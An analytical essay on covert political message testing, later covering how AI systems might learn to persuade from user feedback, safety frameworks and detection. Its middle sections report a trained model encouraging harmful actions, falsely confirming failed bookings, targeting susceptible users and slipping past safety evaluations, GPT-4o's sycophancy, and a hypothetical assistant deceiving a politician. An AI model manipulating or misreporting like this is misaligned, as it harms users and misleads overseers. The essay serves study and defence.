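Suppose an operator can reach a million people once each and has five messages whose true effects have a spread of 0.5 points. It shows each message to the same number of people, picks the winner, and shows that to everyone who is left. The people in the test see an average message, so they add nothing to the gain over a random choice. The total gain is:

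**extra votes = (1,000,000 − people in the test) × selection gain / 100**

The table uses the selection-gain formula with a yes-or-no question.

| People tested per message | People left for the winner | Selection gain (points) | Extra votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 995,000 | 0.18 | 1,740 |
| 10,000 | 950,000 | 0.41 | 3,910 |
| 25,000 | 875,000 | 0.49 | 4,300 |
| 50,000 | 750,000 | 0.53 | 3,980 |

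The best choice is to test each message on about 25,000 people, which uses an eighth of the audience. The operator would pick the wrong message more often with a smaller test and have too few people left to show the winner to with a larger one. An operator that knew the best message in advance would gain about 5,800 votes. Rehearsal could therefore add at most about 1,500 votes for an operator that can also run a good test at the start of the push.

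These figures are generous because they assume that messages work as well as they do in a survey and that the operator can measure the outcome for everyone in the test, which the secret ballot prevents. On the other hand, the operator might be able to show the winning message to people who saw a losing one, which would reduce the loss from testing.

The gain from testing depends heavily on how much the messages' effects differ. If the spread were 0.05 points instead of 0.5, an equally reliable test would need a hundred times as many people, because its standard error would also have to be ten times smaller. Matching the reliability of a test on 10,000 people per message would take a million per message, or five million in total, which is five times as many people as the operator can reach. With 10,000 people per message, the operator's gain would fall from 3,910 votes to about 55. The most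 it could gain with any size of test is about 97 votes, and it would have to use nearly a third of its audience for testing.

### Does the winner keep its lead?

An operator can avoid using up the audience for its push by rehearsing on other people, perhaps months earlier or in another country. The result is then useful only if it transfers. Let r be the correlation between the messages' true effects in the rehearsal and in the push. If the effects are equally spread out in both:

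**gain in the push = r × selection gain in the rehearsal**

Testing five messages on 10,000 people each gives a selection gain of 0.41 points. The operator keeps 0.33 points of that in the push if r is 0.8, and 0.08 points if r is 0.2. If the messages differ less in the push than in the rehearsal, the gain shrinks in the same proportion.

If the operator tests each message on 50,000 people elsewhere and then shows the winner to the full million, it gains about 5,310 votes multiplied by r. This beats the 4,300 votes it could win by testing on the target audience only if r is at least 0.81. Rehearsal is therefore most useful to an operator that can't test during the push, perhaps because it lacks time or can't measure results without drawing attention. In that case, any positive correlation makes rehearsal better than choosing a message at random.

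Some evidence suggests that ad test results hold up over a few months. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed data from several studies that tested policy ads and retested them six months later. The ads that did better in the first test also tended to do better in the second. They also cite a study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in which seven ads had similar effects at different points in the 2016 campaign. They still consider how well results hold up an open question, and they call it crucial to whether campaigns should run experiments at all.

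General lessons seem to transfer less well than particular ads. The features that predicted success in 2018 mostly failed to predict it in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues also cite O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of 30 meta-analyses on message design, which found that the effect of a design choice varied considerably from one application to another. This matters for rehearsal because an operator can rarely reuse an old message word for word. An ad about one candidate's record is no use against the next candidate, so the operator has to carry over a more general lesson, such as "make people angry", and the evidence of transfer is weakest for lessons of that kind.

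An operator would also find it hard to measure r for its own messages. If it tested a set of messages on 1,000 people each and retested them later, with a spread of 0.5 points, the two sets of results would correlate at only about 0.09 even if every message kept the same effect, because most of the variation is chance. The operator would need to retest roughly 950 messages to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that correlation from zero. With 10,000 people per message, the expected correlation would be 0.5, and about 30 messages would be enough. A covert operator that had made only a few small attempts would therefore have no good way to know whether it had learned anything that would last.

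### Persuading people early and late

Transfer over time is especially doubtful for elections between parties. The best evidence is from *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017). It combines 40 earlier field experiments with nine new ones on door-to-door canvassing by Working America, an organisation affiliated with the AFL-CIO union federation. The table shows the average effects on candidate choice in the earlier general-election experiments, in percentage points.

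| When the campaign contacted voters | When researchers measured the effect | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than two months before election day | Immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| More than two months before election day | Later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Within two months of election day | Mostly near election day | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |

If one study with many noisy estimates is left out, the early effect rises to 3.16 points and is clearly above zero. By contrast, contact in the last two months persuades about one voter in 800, according to the best estimate.

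Each row covers different campaigns, so timing may not be the only reason for the pattern. A few studies avoid this problem by following the same tactic over time. Television ads for Rick Perry, then running for governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points when they aired many months before the general election. The effect disappeared within a week, and the same advertising had no detectable effect closer to the election.

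In another study, mailers in state legislative races raised support by 3.0 points when campaigns sent them months before the election and researchers measured the effect immediately. When researchers measured the same voters again closer to election day, the estimated effect was −0.7 points. Mailers sent late had an estimated effect of 1.6 points. The last two estimates have standard errors of more than 2 points, so this study alone can't show that the mailers stopped working.

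In late August and early September 2016, Working America's canvassing in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the effect had vanished by election day. The same kind of canvassing in the last six weeks of the campaign had no measurable effect on the Senate race, and chance does not plausibly explain the difference. But a June experiment on the same race had also found no effect, and the August conversations did not increase support for the presidential candidate. It is therefore too simple to conclude that early contact works and late contact doesn't.

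Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to what voters already know. Early in a campaign, a canvasser can tell people something new or remind them of an issue they haven't been thinking about. By the last weeks, voters have heard both sides from the news, and most follow their party. Overexposure to canvassers is a less likely explanation because most voters in these experiments had received no other persuasive visit.

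Early results also don't show how opponents would react. An opponent doesn't know which voters are in a randomised experiment's treatment group, so it can't aim its reply at them alone. In the decisive push, everyone may see the message that tested best, and an opponent can answer it everywhere. An attack that does well in a quiet month might do much worse once the opponent has prepared a response.

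If every message has almost no effect, knowing which is best is worth very little, even if the best message stays the same. In the survey archive, the spread between ads was about half their average effect. If the same ratio held for contact in the last two months, the spread would be about 0.065 points. Perfect knowledge of the best of five messages would then add about 760 votes per million people reached once, compared with 5,800 in the earlier calculation. At the top of the 95% interval, the gain would be about 3,200 votes.

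Ads in the Swayable archive showed a weaker version of this pattern. Their effects on how favourably people viewed a candidate fell as election day approached, but their effects on vote choice did not clearly fall. However, surveys may miss much of what makes late persuasion hard in practice.

The ranking of messages could also change if their effects fade at different rates. Suppose message A moves people by 4 points and loses half its effect each week, while message B moves them by 3 points and loses a fifth. A wins a test that measures only immediate effects, but two weeks later A's effect is down to 1 point and B's is still about 1.9. A would be the better message to use the day before a vote and B the better one two weeks before, but the test can't show this. Hewitt and colleagues say there is little research on how much messages differ in how fast their effects fade.

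Small attempts look more useful as preparation when voters have no party label to follow, because there is more reason to think a good message will still work close to the vote. Across experiments on ballot measures, nearly all of them conducted close to the vote, campaign contact moved votes by an average of 3.2 points. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, Working America's canvassing raised support for its candidate by about 11 points after a week. The estimate was still about 9 points in the last week of the campaign, though it was too noisy to rule out zero.

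### Learning whom to persuade

The best evidence that early testing helps in a general election is about choosing voters rather than messages. In *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America ran early experiments in several states to find groups of voters who responded to its canvassers. Follow-up studies found that these groups remained persuadable until election day. In one state, targeting them produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. In another, it produced 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in a Senate race.

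This roughly fits the argument for rehearsal, since the organisation used early experiments to decide where to spend its effort at the end. But the evidence for success is weaker than the evidence from the original experiments, because the late studies compared voters whom canvassers happened to reach with voters they didn't, instead of assigning people at random. The estimated effect, averaged over the presidential and Senate races in two states, was about 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 1 point. Kalla and Broockman warn in their longer paper that the apparent successes may be statistical flukes, and say that the strategy works only in some elections and for campaigns with a lot of money and skill.

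An operator can also learn which staff are reliable, how long it takes to make a video, and how to run a proper test, none of which a ranking of messages would show. Hewitt and colleagues cite research by Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, which found that businesses that experiment on their products perform better, partly because experiments lead the whole organisation to learn. These skills probably stay useful longer than a slogan. They also make the argument for rehearsal harder to check, because an operator could gain from practice even if no message won a test.

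### Cambridge Analytica's slogan tests

Two events from 2014 are often described as trial runs for the 2016 American presidential election. One is Cambridge Analytica's work. The political consulting company later helped Donald Trump's campaign target voters. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told CNN (2018) that the company had used focus groups and message tests to try out ideas that became central to the campaign.

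*Judiciary and Oversight Committee Democrats Release Key Takeaways from Interview* (House Judiciary Committee Democrats, 2018) gives the fullest version of Wylie's account. Wylie said that in qualitative research, people talked freely about their concerns, and that some of those discussing immigration said somebody might just build a wall. Quantitative research then tested messages, and Wylie's "understanding" was that these included the exact words "Drain the Swamp". Much of this work began in spring 2014, after Steve Bannon, who later ran Trump's campaign, had become the company's vice president and started to direct its research.

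If this account is right, Cambridge Analytica tested themes about two years before the push in which a candidate used them. That would be a remarkable case of transfer, but the published evidence leaves out most of what is needed to establish it. The interview excerpts omit how many people took part, what the alternatives were and how any slogan scored. Wylie told an interviewer the company had found "pockets of Americans" to whom these ideas really appealed, which suggests some kind of result but doesn't show that the slogans changed anybody's vote.

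The link between the tests and the campaign is inferred from matching words. According to Fox Business' *Whistleblower gives behind-the-scenes look at Trump campaign*, Wylie can't prove that the work helped Trump win, but noticed the campaign using phrases from the research. CNN reports that Wylie left in late 2014, so he wasn't there to see how the campaign chose its slogans. Bannon could have passed the results on. But focus group members had brought up the wall themselves, so a candidate who listened to similar voters could have had the same idea without any test.

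The tests also can't have been simply a planned rehearsal for Trump's campaign, because the company was still working for one of his rivals, Ted Cruz, in the spring of 2015, according to The Week's *Cambridge Analytica was testing Trump campaign themes in 2014, whistleblower says*. More plausibly, Bannon was looking for themes that some candidate could use. That would still be learning from low-stakes tests, but it is less direct preparation than testing five messages and running the best one.

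### The Columbian Chemicals hoax

The other supposed trial run was a fake disaster. On the morning of 11 September 2014, residents of St. Mary Parish in Louisiana received text messages warning of toxic fumes. Dozens of fake Twitter accounts posted hundreds of tweets about an explosion at the local Columbian Chemicals plant and sent them to journalists and politicians. The hoaxers had also made working copies of local news websites, a doctored image of CNN's home page and a video in which ISIS appeared to claim responsibility. About two hours after the first text, the company announced that the story was false.

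These details come from the journalist Adrian Chen's 2015 investigation for The New York Times Magazine, which StopFake republished. Chen traced the hoax to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that employed hundreds of people to post under false identities. Most of the accounts had posted through a tool hosted on a domain once registered to Mikhail Burchik. Leaked documents listed a Mikhail Burchik, with the same email address, as the agency's executive director. Burchik denied working there. The narrator of the fake ISIS video also sounded like the one in a propaganda video linked to the agency's building. This evidence is circumstantial but consistent.

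The purpose of the hoax is much less certain. In 2018, American prosecutors charged members of the agency with interfering in the 2016 election. StMaryNow's *Organization in Russia indictments was linked to 2014 St. Mary alert hoax* notes that the indictments don't mention the hoax. According to the indictments, though, two agency employees visited Louisiana and eight other states in June 2014 to gather intelligence for its operations. The newspaper raises the possibility that the hoax was a test run for later political work. Duval Arthur, the parish's emergency director, said he didn't know why anyone had done it, unless it was to see how officials would respond or whether outsiders could take over the text-alert system.

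The hoax would have been useless as a message test because there was no second message to compare with the first. It could have been a rehearsal of logistics, in which the operators learned how quickly officials would deny the story, whether journalists would repeat it, and which accounts would survive. Two more hoaxes followed on 13 December, both set in Atlanta. Many of the same accounts spread a false story about an Ebola outbreak, and a different set of accounts spread one about a police shooting. The Ebola hashtag briefly trended in the city.

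The first hoax left the operators with accounts that they later reused. But the December hoaxes used much the same methods, fake videos and a new hashtag, so there is little sign that the operators had changed their approach because of the results. Much of the agency's later work was quite different. *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (DiResta, Shaffer and colleagues) analysed data that platforms had given to the US Senate. It found that the agency's Facebook and Instagram pages mostly built communities around a shared identity, such as being Black, Texan or Christian, and mixed political posts in with the rest. If the agency learned anything about persuasion from the hoaxes, it may have been that building an audience worked better than inventing a disaster, but no published document shows it drawing that conclusion.

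### Would AI swarms make rehearsal work?

Some researchers expect AI to make this kind of learning much faster. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025; published in *Science* in January 2026) describe groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards a shared goal and adapt to how people respond, with little human supervision. They predict that such swarms "may run millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning variants at machine speed. They also imagine agents running thousands of experiments an hour to discourage particular groups from voting or to mobilise them.

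The paper's historical example is the Internet Research Agency's work on Twitter in 2016. Only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues say that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that cost and the slow pace of trying new approaches limited its human staff, limits that AI could remove. They therefore don't conclude from the 2016 results that covert influence is harmless.

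This explanation may be partly right, but faster testing would help only if the agency's main problem was choosing the wrong messages. Its content was concentrated among so few users, which suggests that reaching people was also a problem. Gary Marcus, one of the paper's 22 authors, acknowledges in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that the direct persuasive effects of earlier botnets were hard to detect. If outside researchers can't detect an effect after the fact with a large dataset, it would also be hard for a swarm to use that effect as feedback.

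Running more tests doesn't help by itself, because the number of people who respond limits how much a swarm can learn. Suppose a swarm gets responses from ten million people. If it runs a million tests, each comparing two messages on ten people, and the messages have a spread of 0.5 points, the better message will win about 51% of the time. If it instead tests five messages on two million people each, it will almost always pick the best message or one nearly as good.

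A swarm could partly get around this problem by combining its small tests. If each theme had thousands of messages, the swarm could compare the themes' average results, or train a reward model on the results of all the messages. Meta's reward model for ads suggests that this works to some degree, but Meta trained it on clicks, which the company could count exactly.

Engagement would also be the easiest outcome for a swarm to learn to increase. Distinguishing a 1% reply rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 views of each message, whereas detecting a half-point difference in persuasion takes 157,000 people per message. A system that learned from the fastest feedback would therefore probably become good at provoking replies long before it became good at changing minds. Provoking replies could still do damage, especially if the operator aimed to harass people or make public discussion unpleasant.

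The way swarms are supposed to work would also make their tests less reliable. Schroeder and colleagues worry that agents could create a false impression of agreement that spreads from person to person. If people who saw variant A talk to people who saw variant B, the two groups are no longer separate, and the measured difference between the variants shrinks. A swarm could compare whole communities instead, but there are far fewer communities than people.

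If swarms did overcome these problems, the case for rehearsal would be weaker in one respect, because an operator that could run a good test in an afternoon wouldn't need lessons from six months earlier. It could test messages on the audience for the push after seeing the current news and the opponent's latest reply. Schroeder and colleagues also describe agents that stay in a community for long periods and gradually change how it talks. That strategy has no single push to prepare for, and repeated contact might make up for persuasive effects that fade.

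An operator in a general election would still have to compete with the opposing campaign, the news and voters' loyalty to their party, which Kalla and Broockman think make late persuasion so difficult. These obstacles don't depend on well-meaning swarms. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that such swarms could cancel out malicious ones, because platforms often reward outrage and honest groups won't impersonate or deceive people. Malicious swarms would face less resistance on an obscure issue or in a local vote that few people are following.

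Each attempt also gives defenders a chance to notice the operation. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of exposing the network, the network would have a 36% chance of staying hidden through 50 attempts and a 13% chance through 100. The operator could reserve some untested accounts for the push, but a message that did well from the test accounts might do worse from the reserved ones. An open campaign doesn't face this risk because nobody will shut it down for testing its ads.

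Exposure doesn't always stop an operation. Independent researchers and platforms knew about the Internet Research Agency by 2015, more than a year before the 2016 US election, but according to DiResta and colleagues, it continued well into 2018. In 2017, when the media were covering its Facebook and Twitter accounts, it moved much of its activity to Instagram. Over the whole operation, its posts received about 187 million engagements on Instagram and about 77 million on Facebook, although some of the Instagram engagements may have come from click farms. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt what they see online.

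## Could an AI system learn to persuade this way without being told?

In the cases so far, a person chose to persuade and used AI to do it better. But an AI system could become better at influencing people without being asked. It only needs to vary its replies, receive some signal about how people reacted, and repeat what went well. Something like this has already happened by accident in a widely used chatbot, although it learned to please people rather than to change their minds.

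A system could learn from its conversations in three main ways, none of which requires anyone to want persuasion.

| How the system learns | Signal | Who could notice | Aim that is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on user reactions | Thumbs up or thumbs down | The developer, if it checks the right conversations | High ratings |
| Memory carried between sessions | How people responded to earlier replies | The user or the developer, if they read the notes | Any task that depends on people's responses |
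| A developer's tests of whole versions | Average ratings, preferences and usage | Staff who try out the versions themselves | Keeping the version that users prefer |

A chatbot trained to get high user ratings can learn to persuade as a side effect. If users give higher ratings after making a decision they feel good about, the chatbot can get better ratings by talking them into decisions.

### Training on users' ratings

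Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. The model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies thumbs up or thumbs down. Training then made the model more likely to give replies like the popular ones and less likely to give replies like the unpopular ones. The researchers repeated the process with the updated model. This is much like an adaptive test, except that the results change the model that writes the messages as well as the choice of message.

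The model learned different behaviour in each of four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more of them went ahead.
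- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. The smoking example is the closest to unprompted persuasion. Simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the model's later replies more highly, so the model could earn better ratings by changing what users did. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this setup is unrealistic. In the political conversations, the model reinforced users' existing views, which wouldn't move public opinion in any particular direction.

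In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This was a form of microtargeting that nobody had designed. The background information implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the same pattern appeared without that hint.

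A developer could easily have missed the harmful behaviour, because standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after training. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores were the same as before. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to discourage users from booking instead.

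The model didn't need an explicit aim of manipulating people either. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, though the reasoning often showed a willingness to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this is weak evidence about what the model was "trying" to do.

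The experiment had no real users, and training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps. But the problem doesn't seem limited to one small model or to simulated people. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real raters about whether their answers were correct.

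### The GPT-4o update

Six months later, a similar problem reached the public. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. In training the update, OpenAI had added an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

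Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test on a small number of users, which measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version, and the automated evaluations generally looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". None of its release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

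This case is valuable because the users and the product were real. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, including memory, and its account says only that the ratings probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither statement reports whether the model changed anyone's opinions.

An A/B test can make harmful behaviour look like an improvement. Suppose half of all ratings are positive, and a new version manipulates 2% of users, raising their share of positive ratings from 50% to 90%. The overall share rises by 0.8 percentage points. With 100,000 ratings per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so the test would clearly favour the manipulative version.

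A system can learn much less from developers choosing between whole versions than from training on individual replies. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Five yes-or-no decisions can single out at most one of 32 possibilities, whereas in training every rated reply provides a separate signal. OpenAI makes more choices than this, because it also tests many smaller adjustments before combining them. But the larger danger is probably that developers use a version test to approve something the model has already learned in training.

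### Learning through memory

An AI system can also learn through memory, without any change to the model. A chatbot might note that a user dislikes criticism and read the note before their next conversation. An AI agent that arranges appointments might note that people reply sooner when it mentions a deadline. Nobody has to tell the agent to persuade, but it needs a task whose success depends on how people respond.

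There is little evidence about how much systems learn this way. OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Williams and colleagues suggest that users' feedback could, even by accident, lead a chatbot to behave harmfully only with those users.

A chatbot can learn only crude lessons from one user's history. Suppose one approach gets a good response 60% of the time and another 40%. After 25 tries of each, the better approach will be ahead about nine times in ten. If the true rates are 51% and 49%, the result will be barely better than a coin toss. The chatbot could therefore learn that someone prefers agreement to criticism, but it would struggle to learn which of two similar arguments works better on that person.

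Copies of a system could learn much more if they shared notes. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI advisers in government, points out that persuading many people is harder without shared memory, but copies could coordinate through shared documents. Developers could at least read those documents, which is easier than working out what training has changed inside a model.

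### What the newest evaluations measure

Recent evaluations mostly measure what happens when someone gives a model a persuasive goal. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. About a third of participants read one-sided information cards. The rest talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers also told it to use specific manipulative tactics on half of the people it talked to, and told it not to deceive the other half or invent misinformation.

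In the policy conversations, another language model searched Gemini's replies for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. So a model can use manipulative tactics without specific instructions. But Gemini had a hidden goal in every conversation, so the study can't show whether it would start persuading people on its own. The study also didn't test whether Gemini improved from one conversation to the next.

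Both versions of Gemini changed more people's views on policy than the cards did, but adding manipulative instructions made no significant difference. If manipulative tactics add little to ordinary argument, training a system to change minds may not strongly favour them. On health supplements, though, only the version with manipulative instructions changed more people's preferences than the cards did.

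Results from one setting may also not hold in another. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, India differed significantly from the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Gemini also used more manipulative tactics with simulated participants than with real ones, which is a reason for caution about experiments that use only simulated users.

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that how leading models ranked on manipulation changed from task to task. The most extreme behaviour appeared only when prompts explicitly permitted it, and the researchers don't expect substantial harm in the near term from the behaviour they measured. Mentioning performance incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect. That is mildly reassuring about ordinary prompts, but telling a model that performance matters is very different from rewarding performance over many rounds of training.

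### Could practice make AI far more persuasive than people?

Some researchers expect AI to become much more persuasive by learning from very large numbers of conversations. Williams and colleagues think better training methods would make learned manipulation more effective, especially if those methods work over longer conversations. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of AI agents to learn from millions of small tests.

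Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much lower limit on AI's persuasive ability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that persuasion involves so much unavoidable error that people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. A reply, *AI is not normal technology*, expects both this prediction and a similar one about forecasting to fail.

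Later evidence counts against the claim that trained people are near the limit. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI moved opinions by about 13.9 points in the first two experiments, while the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9. AI also raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers whose firm had worked for the charity for years. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*, Clark (2026) covers the study under the heading "Superpersuasion" and calls the results definitive.

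Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction is still largely untested. People give up nothing by changing a survey answer, and they could donate at most £1 from a study bonus. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a test involving a £20 donation, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

The same study provides some of the best evidence on how much human persuaders learn from practice. The researchers gave 43 elite debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed each debater how far each of their roughly 20 earlier conversations had moved the other person's opinion, and what AI would have written instead. Their persuasive effect rose by an estimated 1.0 point, which was not distinguishable from zero. The fundraisers had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they moved policy opinions less than the debaters had before coaching (6.9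 points versus 8.3). But the fundraisers' experience was in a different kind of persuasion.

Twenty conversations are too few to learn much from. If individual results have a standard deviation of 15 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, the average of 20 results has a standard error of 3.4 points. The researchers estimated that persuaders within the same group typically differed by only about 0.7 points.

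An AI system could combine far more conversations. Suppose 300 million people use a chatbot each week and one in a hundred rates a reply. Those 3 million ratings would be enough for about nine comparisons, each able to reliably detect a half-point difference. A reward model could also combine weaker evidence from many more replies.

But ratings measure whether people liked a reply, and a developer would have to ask further questions to find out whether it changed their minds. A contributor to *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a LessWrong discussion, thinks training could improve persuasion but that the feedback loop is long. The contributor guesses that AI will become superhuman at mathematics well before it becomes superhuman at persuasion. A computer can check a proof immediately, while a change in someone's vote may take months to appear and is usually hidden.

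Even good feedback has had limited benefits so far. In the *Levers* experiments, a reward model trained on measured changes in opinion added only about two points for open models and less for commercial ones. The UK AI Security Institute still considers such data sensitive and doesn't allow researchers to share most transcripts from the debater study, partly because transcripts marked with changes in opinion could help someone train a persuasive model.

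AI's current advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can provide. Limiting AI to human speed and message length cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If each tripling of claims adds about 4 points, the next 4 points would require more than 100 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes. Few people would read that many, so there is probably a limit to how persuasive this method can become, though a system might discover a better method.

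The effects had also faded five to ten months later, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for the human persuaders. Practice therefore seems more likely to add a few points than to multiply the effect, at least while systems learn only from what people say immediately afterwards.

### Trust instead of practice

AI could also become extremely persuasive without learning which arguments work. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* imagines a politician whose AI assistant has long given excellent advice. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and expensive repairs followed. The assistant now falsely claims that a longtime adviser is disloyal. Staff and outside reports seem to confirm the claim, but both rely on the same AI. The politician has good reason to believe the assistant because it has usually been right.

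In this story, the many low-stakes conversations matter because they make the politician more trusting, even if the assistant learns nothing from them about persuasion. The argument assumes that the system is very capable and is trying to deceive people, and that no other AI system exposes the lie. According to the essay, such a system would probably convince most people of slightly crazy claims, but it probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

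Beth Barnes makes a related argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). Barnes doesn't expect short conversations with untrusted strangers to easily change how people act on important matters, but thinks friends and partners probably have much more influence. If people spend a lot of time with AI, it could therefore have a very large effect without superhuman skill. The eight-week study by Velez and colleagues is some evidence against this, though participants had used their assistant for weeks rather than years.

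### How safety frameworks treat manipulation

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google would then have to judge the remaining risk acceptable, with a written safety case, before releasing the model outside the company. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says the research is at an early stage. It doesn't recommend the most costly security measures,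 because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

The framework treats manipulation as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. A chatbot that learned from user ratings to manipulate people would involve no such actor. Google's tests could still detect the ability, since the threshold depends on what a model can do, not how it learned to. But a test of ability wouldn't show how often the model manipulates people in ordinary use, so Akbulut and colleagues measured both.

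The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it requires providers to always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a risk is unacceptable, they must reduce it and assess it again. The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative practices.

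Akbulut and colleagues point out that this ban applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They argue for counting manipulative behaviour even when it fails, because developers can observe it before release. They also count smaller harms, since a minor harm to each user could add up to a large one across society.

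## What can detect or limit covert message testing?

Investigators can often find a covert network once they can connect many of its accounts, but these connections don't show whether the network was comparing messages. European and American rules restrict hidden sponsorship, the use of personal data and harmful manipulation by AI, but the main ones don't ban message testing itself. A general ban would be hard to justify, because open campaigns, charities and health agencies run the same kinds of test.

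### The traces of repeated testing

A covert test on social media has to be fairly large to be informative, which makes it easier to notice. The Iranian operation STORM-2035, for example, would have needed nearly 200 tweets to compare two wordings, and anyone who saw them all would have found the same two texts over and over.

The table lists the main traces and why none of them is proof on its own.

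| Trace | Who can see it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for many versions of a message, followed by requests that include the results | The AI developer | An advertising agency doing ordinary work |
| Near-identical posts from accounts of about the same age | The platform and, in part, the public | Supporters sharing a text that a campaign suggested |
| Many versions of one paid ad, then heavy spending on one of them | Anyone, if a public archive lists the ads | An open campaign's A/B test |
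| Websites that share a server or registration details | Anyone who checks the records | One publisher with several sites |

AI developers have found plenty of repetition, but they have not found operators feeding back results, which would show a test. Anthropic describes an operation, linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, that reused one file of instructions across hundreds of sessions. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, but the operator's software kept requesting the same fixed batches. Anthropic has built detection systems based on the behaviour it saw in both cases.

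Platforms can compare accounts in a similar way. In the "Tech and Tariffs" case, OpenAI found a group of X accounts quoting the same post by an unrelated user. The accounts were all created in late 2025 and had few posts and few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them without OpenAI's help.

Shared web hosting can also reveal that sites are connected. The French agency LKM's roughly 70 news sites looked independent, but Anthropic's investigators used their shared hosting to trace them to a single operator account.

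### Why one message reveals little

*AI-driven disinformation* reports that in July 2024 US authorities exposed nearly 1,000 fake accounts that Russian intelligence services ran with a tool called Meliorator. Each account had a realistic picture, a plausible name and a backstory, so any one of them could have passed for a real person's.

Software that recognises AI-written text isn't enough to detect covert message testing. Suppose one post in 1,000 comes from a covert operation that uses AI, and a detector flags 90% of those posts and 5% of all others. Out of 100,000 posts, it will flag 90 covert ones and 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged posts will be covert.

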